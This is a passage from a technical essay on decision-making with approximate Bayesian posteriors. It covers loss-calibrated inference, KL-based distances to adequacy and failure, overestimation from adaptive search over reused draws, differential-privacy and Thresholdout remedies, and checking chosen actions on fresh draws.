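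Because the network learns from outcomes, it can correct errors in the model as well as in the computation. When Kuśmierczyk and colleagues fitted a straight line to strongly curved data, a network without the penalty produced decisions that followed the data instead of the line. This is a problem for users who want decisions consistent with their model. The method also needs many similar decisions with known outcomes, which a power plant operator facing a possible meltdown doesn't have. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, also apply their correction after inference, so it works with any method of approximating the posterior.

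### Distances to adequacy and to failure

Plummer also measures how much an approximation would have to change to become or stop being ε-adequate. For an approximation q and an action a, let I(a) be the smallest value of KL(r‖q) over all distributions r that make a optimal. The distance to adequacy is the smallest I(a) among actions with regret at most ε. The distance to failure is the infimum of I(a) over actions with regret greater than ε.

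In the power plant example, suppose again that an approximation wrongly puts the probability of overheating at 0.5%. Raising it to the threshold of 1% while leaving the shape of q unchanged on each side of the critical temperature costs

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.005) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.995) = 0.0019 nats

which is the distance to adequacy. Raising it to the correct 3% would cost 0.029 nats, so repairing the decision takes much less information than repairing the probability. If the approximation already gives 3%, its distance to failure is 0.0092 nats. Any exact posterior p with KL(p‖q) below 0.0092 would therefore also favor shutting down. Pinsker's inequality supports the same conclusion only when the divergence is below 0.0008.

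Correcting an overconfident approximation q can require a large change in KL divergence. Suppose the action is to report an estimate of one unknown number, the loss is the squared error, and q is normal with standard deviation s. If the mean of q is off by 0.5 and the permitted regret is 0.04, the mean has to move by 0.3 to reduce the error to 0.2. The KL divergence between the original and shifted normals is 0.3²/(2s²) nats, which is 0.045 for s = 1 and 4.5 for s = 0.1.

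These distances describe when an approximation is good enough, but a user cannot certify an approximation with them alone, because knowing which actions have small regret requires the exact posterior. The calculation with 0.0092 nats avoids this requirement because it concerns only a change of the optimal action, but it needs a bound on KL(p‖q), which is usually unknown.

In Plummer's worked case, the exact posterior for four unknowns is normal with means of 0 and variances of 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.70 and the last two a correlation of 0.35, with no correlation between the pairs. Each approximation keeps at most one of the correlations. One decision is to estimate the variance of (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2, and the other to estimate that of (θ₃ + θ₄)/√2, both with squared-error loss:

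| Correlation kept | KL(q‖p) | Regret for the first pair | Regret for the second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair only | 0.074 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| Second pair only | 0.624 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.698 | 0.49 | 0.1225 |

An approximation that keeps only the first pair's correlation has a much smaller KL divergence than one that keeps only the second pair's. But for a decision about the second pair, the first approximation is no better than keeping neither correlation, while the second is exact.

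For decisions with several continuous components, Plummer ranks the directions in which the action can move by their regret per nat. If the exact posterior may differ from a baseline by up to ρ nats, the approximation can omit directions whose regret is at most ε/ρ per nat. This result is accurate only for small changes. In an example with two unknowns, a factorized approximation cannot represent their covariance, which causes regret of up to 4ωρ, where ω is the weight of covariance errors in the loss. With ω = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this is 0.02.

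### When the utility or the actions change

The table also shows the disadvantage of fitting an approximation to one decision. A user who cared only about the second pair would choose the approximation that is exact for it, but later using it for a decision about the first pair would give a regret of 0.49. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues point out that loss-calibrated inference requires knowing the utility in advance and a new run for each utility. Their own method avoids the new run but still has to train another network.

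New actions can cause the same problem, even if the utilities of the old ones stay the same. Suppose an approximation puts the probability of overheating at 1.5% instead of the correct 3%. The operator correctly shuts the plant down and has no regret. An engineer then offers a third option, reduced power, with utility 0.998 if the plant stays cool and 0.6 if it overheats. Its expected utility under the approximation is 0.992, so the operator prefers it to shutting down, which has utility 0.99. Its true expected utility is 0.986, so the regret is 0.004. A known limit on the total variation distance would have bounded the regret for the new option before anyone proposed it.

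## Searching with the same samples and checking with new ones

An optimizer usually estimates a few actions and uses the results to decide what to try next, rather than working through a complete list. It makes all these estimates from the same draws. Its queries are called adaptive because they depend on earlier answers. Adaptive queries can lead to an action with a badly wrong estimate after far fewer queries than a search in a fixed order would need. A second set of draws, not used in the search, can show how good that action really is.

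### Counting the actions a search could reach

For an adaptive search, the union bound has to cover every action the search could have reached with different draws. The number of such actions may be hard to find if the user did not fix a list in advance.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds the error from reusing draws by counting the answers a search could receive from them. Suppose a search proposes one action at a time and learns only whether that action beats the current best. The draws affect the search only through these yes-or-no answers, so after 1,000 answers it can have ended on at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different actions. For utilities between 0 and 1, the union bound then implies that 3.5 million independent draws are enough to keep the error to at most 0.01 with 95% probability.

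The number is smaller if most answers are "no". If the search stops after at most 20 improvements, a search over a million candidates has at most about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of answers, and 1.4 million draws are enough. A search that receives numerical estimates gets more information from each query, so the number of actions it could reach grows faster.

### Choosing 10,000 signs

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, give an example in which a natural search goes badly wrong. Suppose θ consists of k = 10,000 payoffs, which are independent under the posterior and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For each payoff, an investor chooses a sign sᵢ, which is +1 to bet on it and −1 to bet against it. The utility is

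u(s, θ) = (s₁θ₁ + s₂θ₂ + … + sₖθₖ) / √k

Every combination of signs has an expected utility of 0 and a variance of 1. With n = 10,000 draws, the standard error for any combination fixed in advance is 0.01.

The investor estimates the mean of each payoff and gives it the sign of its sample mean. A sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its absolute value is 0.008 on average. The chosen signs make all 10,000 contributions positive, and the estimate for the chosen action averages

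√(2/π) · √(k/n) ≈ 0.80

This is 80 standard errors above the true value. It varies little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.006. If the investor could have kept cash instead, with a utility of 0.5, the regret is 0.5.

The search makes only 10,001 queries, one for each payoff and one for the chosen action. If the investor had fixed 10,001 actions in advance, the largest overestimate would average at most 0.01 · √(2 ln 10,001), or 0.043. But the search could have ended on any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of signs, for which the same formula gives 1.18, much closer to the actual 0.80. Only the last query depends on earlier answers, so one adaptive step is enough to cause an overestimate this large.

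More generally, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, report that after seeing plain sample averages for about α²n queries, an analyst can find a query whose sample average is wrong by α. The error after k queries can therefore grow like √(k/n), compared with √((ln k)/n) when the queries are fixed in advance. Reducing the overestimate to 0.01 in the example with signs would take 64 million draws.

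### Adding noise to the answers

Adaptive data analysis studies this problem. It usually considers a fixed data set and a program that answers queries about the population the data came from. Here the draws are the data and the posterior is the population.

Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the program should add random noise to its answers. Suppose it adds noise with standard deviation τ to each sample mean in the example. If τ is much larger than 0.01, the noise determines most of the signs, and the overestimate falls to about

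√(2/π) · √k / (nτ)

Adding noise with τ = 0.1 reduces the overestimate from 0.80 to 0.08, but gives each answer a typical error of 0.1. Reducing both the noise and the overestimate to 0.01 takes about 800,000 draws, compared with 64 million to reach the same overestimate without noise.

The general proof uses differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect personal data. It requires that replacing any one draw barely changes the probability of any set of answers. Dwork and colleagues (2014) prove that if the answers have this property, an analyst who sees only the answers is very unlikely to find a query whose sample average is far from its true value, however the analyst chooses the queries.

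Later work reduced the number of draws. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, proved a bound that nearly matches the known lower limit. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large:

| Method | Draws for k queries with error α | k = 10,000 and α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance, plain averages | 1/α² | 10,000 |
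| Adaptive queries, plain averages | k/α² | 100 million |
| Adaptive queries, added noise (Bassily and colleagues) | √k/α² | 1 million |
| Adaptive queries, corrected weights (Gribelyuk and colleagues) | √k/α + 1/α² | 20,000 |

The method of Gribelyuk and colleagues divides the draws into several blocks. The first block answers the queries with a weighted average, and each further block checks the one before it. When the predictions of two neighbouring blocks differ by more than a threshold, the program adjusts the blocks' weights to bring the predictions closer together. The last block keeps equal weights. Blocks near the end need fewer corrections, so they reveal less about their draws and stay accurate for longer.

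Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, prove that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries in general, assuming that one-way functions exist (a standard assumption in cryptography). In their proof, the analyst uses the answers to work out which draws the program holds, then asks a query for which those draws are unrepresentative. If θ has at least about n² dimensions, the limit applies even to methods with unlimited computing power.

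The proof assumes a hostile analyst who knows the true distribution, unlike most ordinary optimizers. However, *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found a similar limit for analysts who don't know the distribution. The paper also proves that a program that adds no randomness of its own can fail after about n ln n queries. The analyst in this second proof needs unlimited computing power to rule out, after each query, the sets of draws that don't fit the answers.

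The problem is easier for distributions that are well spread relative to a known prior. For these, *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) gives an efficient method that needs a number of draws growing only with the logarithm of the number of queries. A posterior that the data have concentrated in a small region would probably not meet this condition.

Most of this theory also assumes independent draws. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that, under natural conditions, no method can answer more than about n adaptive queries on correlated data. We can infer little from this worst-case result about a Markov chain that converges quickly, but it means a user cannot simply apply the bounds for independent draws to a chain.

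### Evaluating the finalist on new draws

Someone who works with a posterior has an option that someone with a fixed data set lacks, which is to make more draws. They can use one set for the search and another to evaluate the action it ends on. Write Û′ for an estimate from the second set. Once the search is over, the chosen action â no longer changes, and the second set is independent of it. The pointwise guarantee therefore applies:

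P( |Û′(â) − U(â)| ≤ ε | first set of draws ) ≥ 1 − δ

This holds for every possible first set, so it also holds overall. With utilities between 0 and 1, 10,000 new independent draws give a margin of 0.0136 with 95% probability, regardless of how many actions the search compared or how it chose them. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ actions, a uniform guarantee with the same margin would take 19 million draws.

In the example with signs, the new estimate is centered on the true value of 0, with a standard error of 0.01, so the investor sees that the action is not worth 0.80 and can keep the cash.

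If the user compares ten finalists on the same new draws, the union bound raises the margin from 0.0136 to 0.0173, and the user can then safely pick the best of the ten. The second set of draws can often be much larger than the first. Kleywegt and Shapiro point out that the work needed to solve a sample problem grows at least linearly with the number of draws, and often exponentially, whereas evaluating one action usually takes little computation.

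With Markov chain Monte Carlo, the user should start a new run, because continuing the old one would mean starting from a point that helped select the action. The margin is also larger than for independent draws.

New draws can also help during the search. If the queries come in a few rounds and depend only on answers from earlier rounds, the user can draw a new set of samples for each round. The total number of samples then grows with the number of rounds and only logarithmically with the number of queries. Dwork and colleagues (2014) achieve a similar rate even when the boundaries between rounds are unknown. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out that knowing the number of rounds lets an analyst calculate an error bound in advance.

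### Estimating the regret

The new draws estimate the value of the chosen action, but regret also depends on the value of the best one. Norkin, Pflug and Ruszczynski suggested a way to estimate the difference, called the optimality gap, and Mak, Morton and Wood developed it further. As Shapiro describes it, the user solves M new sample problems, each with its own n draws, and averages their highest estimates. They then subtract the chosen action's estimate from a separate, large set of draws:

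estimated gap = (average of the M highest estimates) − Û′(â)

The highest estimate in a sample problem is too high on average, so the estimated gap is too large on average:

E[estimated gap] = regret of â + bias of the highest estimate

The M separate results also give a standard error for their average. If the action was chosen by solving a sample problem with n draws, the expected gap equals the average overestimate of its value, so the procedure measures the optimizer's curse directly. In the example with signs, the estimated gap is about 0.80 even though every combination of signs is equally good.

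Mak and colleagues also proposed a version that evaluates the chosen action on the same draws used in each repeated problem. Errors that the actions share then cancel, so the estimated gap varies less. But Shapiro notes that this does not reduce the bias. Reducing the bias requires more draws in each repeated problem, since solving more problems of the same size only makes the average more precise.

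For utilities between 0 and 1, a single sample problem already gives a bound that is valid for any number of draws. The highest estimate is at least Û(a\*), and a\* does not depend on the draws, so a pointwise guarantee is enough for it. Together with n′ new draws for the chosen action, Hoeffding's inequality gives

U(a\*) − U(â) ≤ max Û(a) − Û′(â) + √( ln(2/δ)/(2n) ) + √( ln(2/δ)/(2n′) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose both sets contain 10,000 independent draws, the search reports 0.72 and the new draws give 0.70. The regret is then at most 0.02 + 0.0136 + 0.0136, or about 0.047, with 95% probability. This holds for any set of actions, even an infinite one, but the bound is of little use if the highest estimate is far too high.

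Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2016), in *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program*, also limit how far too high it can be. Their result covers utilities that are concave in the action and may be unbounded, as long as their tails are light. If the actions form a ball of radius 1, the highest estimate is within ε of U(a\*) with probability at least 1 − δ when

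n ≥ 2.23 (M₁ + 4M₂)² ln(4/δ) / ε²

Here M₁ measures how much the utility of an action varies with θ, and M₂ measures how much its gradient varies. With M₁ = M₂ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 24,000 draws are enough in any number of dimensions.

The dimension can still matter through M₂. Suppose the investor in the example with signs can choose any vector of length at most 1 instead of only signs. The gradient is then θ, whose length is about √k, or 100. M₂ must be at least about that large, so the required number of draws grows in proportion to k. Guigues and colleagues say they know of no general procedure for bounding M₁ and M₂, and they derive bounds separately for each of their test problems. In the cases they tabulate, their intervals are two to eight times as wide as a theoretical minimum.

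They also show that a good estimate of the best value does not guarantee a good action. For every number of dimensions that is three or more, they construct a problem with no more draws than dimensions. With a probability of at least 63%, the sample problem has an optimal solution whose regret is at least a fixed fraction of the largest possible regret. The user therefore still has to evaluate the chosen action on new draws.

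### What the check cannot repair

An accurate estimate of the chosen action's value doesn't show whether the search rejected a better action. Suppose the best action is worth 0.9, but the search underestimated it and chose one worth 0.6. New draws for the chosen action will confirm its value of 0.6, but they won't reveal the regret of 0.3. An estimate of the gap in value between the best and chosen actions can reveal this loss, but only if the optimizer finds the highest estimated value in each repeated problem, or an upper bound on it. If a local search stops at the same mediocre action every time, the estimated gap will be near zero.

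The guarantee also no longer holds if the results of the check are used to continue the search. Suppose the investor with the 10,000 payoffs flips one sign at a time and keeps each change that raises the estimate on the second set of draws. After trying 1,000 signs, that estimate is too high by 0.08 on average, or eight standard errors. After trying all 10,000, it is too high by 0.80, and the second set is no better for checking than the first.

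Dwork and colleagues (2015) designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that allows a second set to be reused for more checks. It compares each candidate's averages on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the average from the first set, so the user learns only that the second set agrees. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the average from the second set with added noise and deducts one from a budget. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the second set, as long as few of them reveal a disagreement.

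Someone who can easily make new draws may find it simpler to use a new set for each check. To guarantee with 95% probability that the error is at most 0.1 in every one of 1,000 checks, the theorem for Thresholdout requires about 1.7 million draws, even with a budget of one disagreement. A thousand separate sets of 530 draws take only 530,000 and allow any number of disagreements. The user has to divide the permitted failure probability among the checks, which widens the margin of error. With 10,000 new draws per check, the margin rises from 0.0136 for a single check to 0.0183 for each of twenty. Thresholdout is more useful when draws are hard to make and the number of checks is very large.

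New draws also repeat any error in the sampler. If a variational approximation underestimates the probability of overheating, estimates from new draws will too. So will estimates from new Markov chains that never leave the cool mode. Even with independent draws from the exact posterior, a check can miss a sufficiently rare loss.
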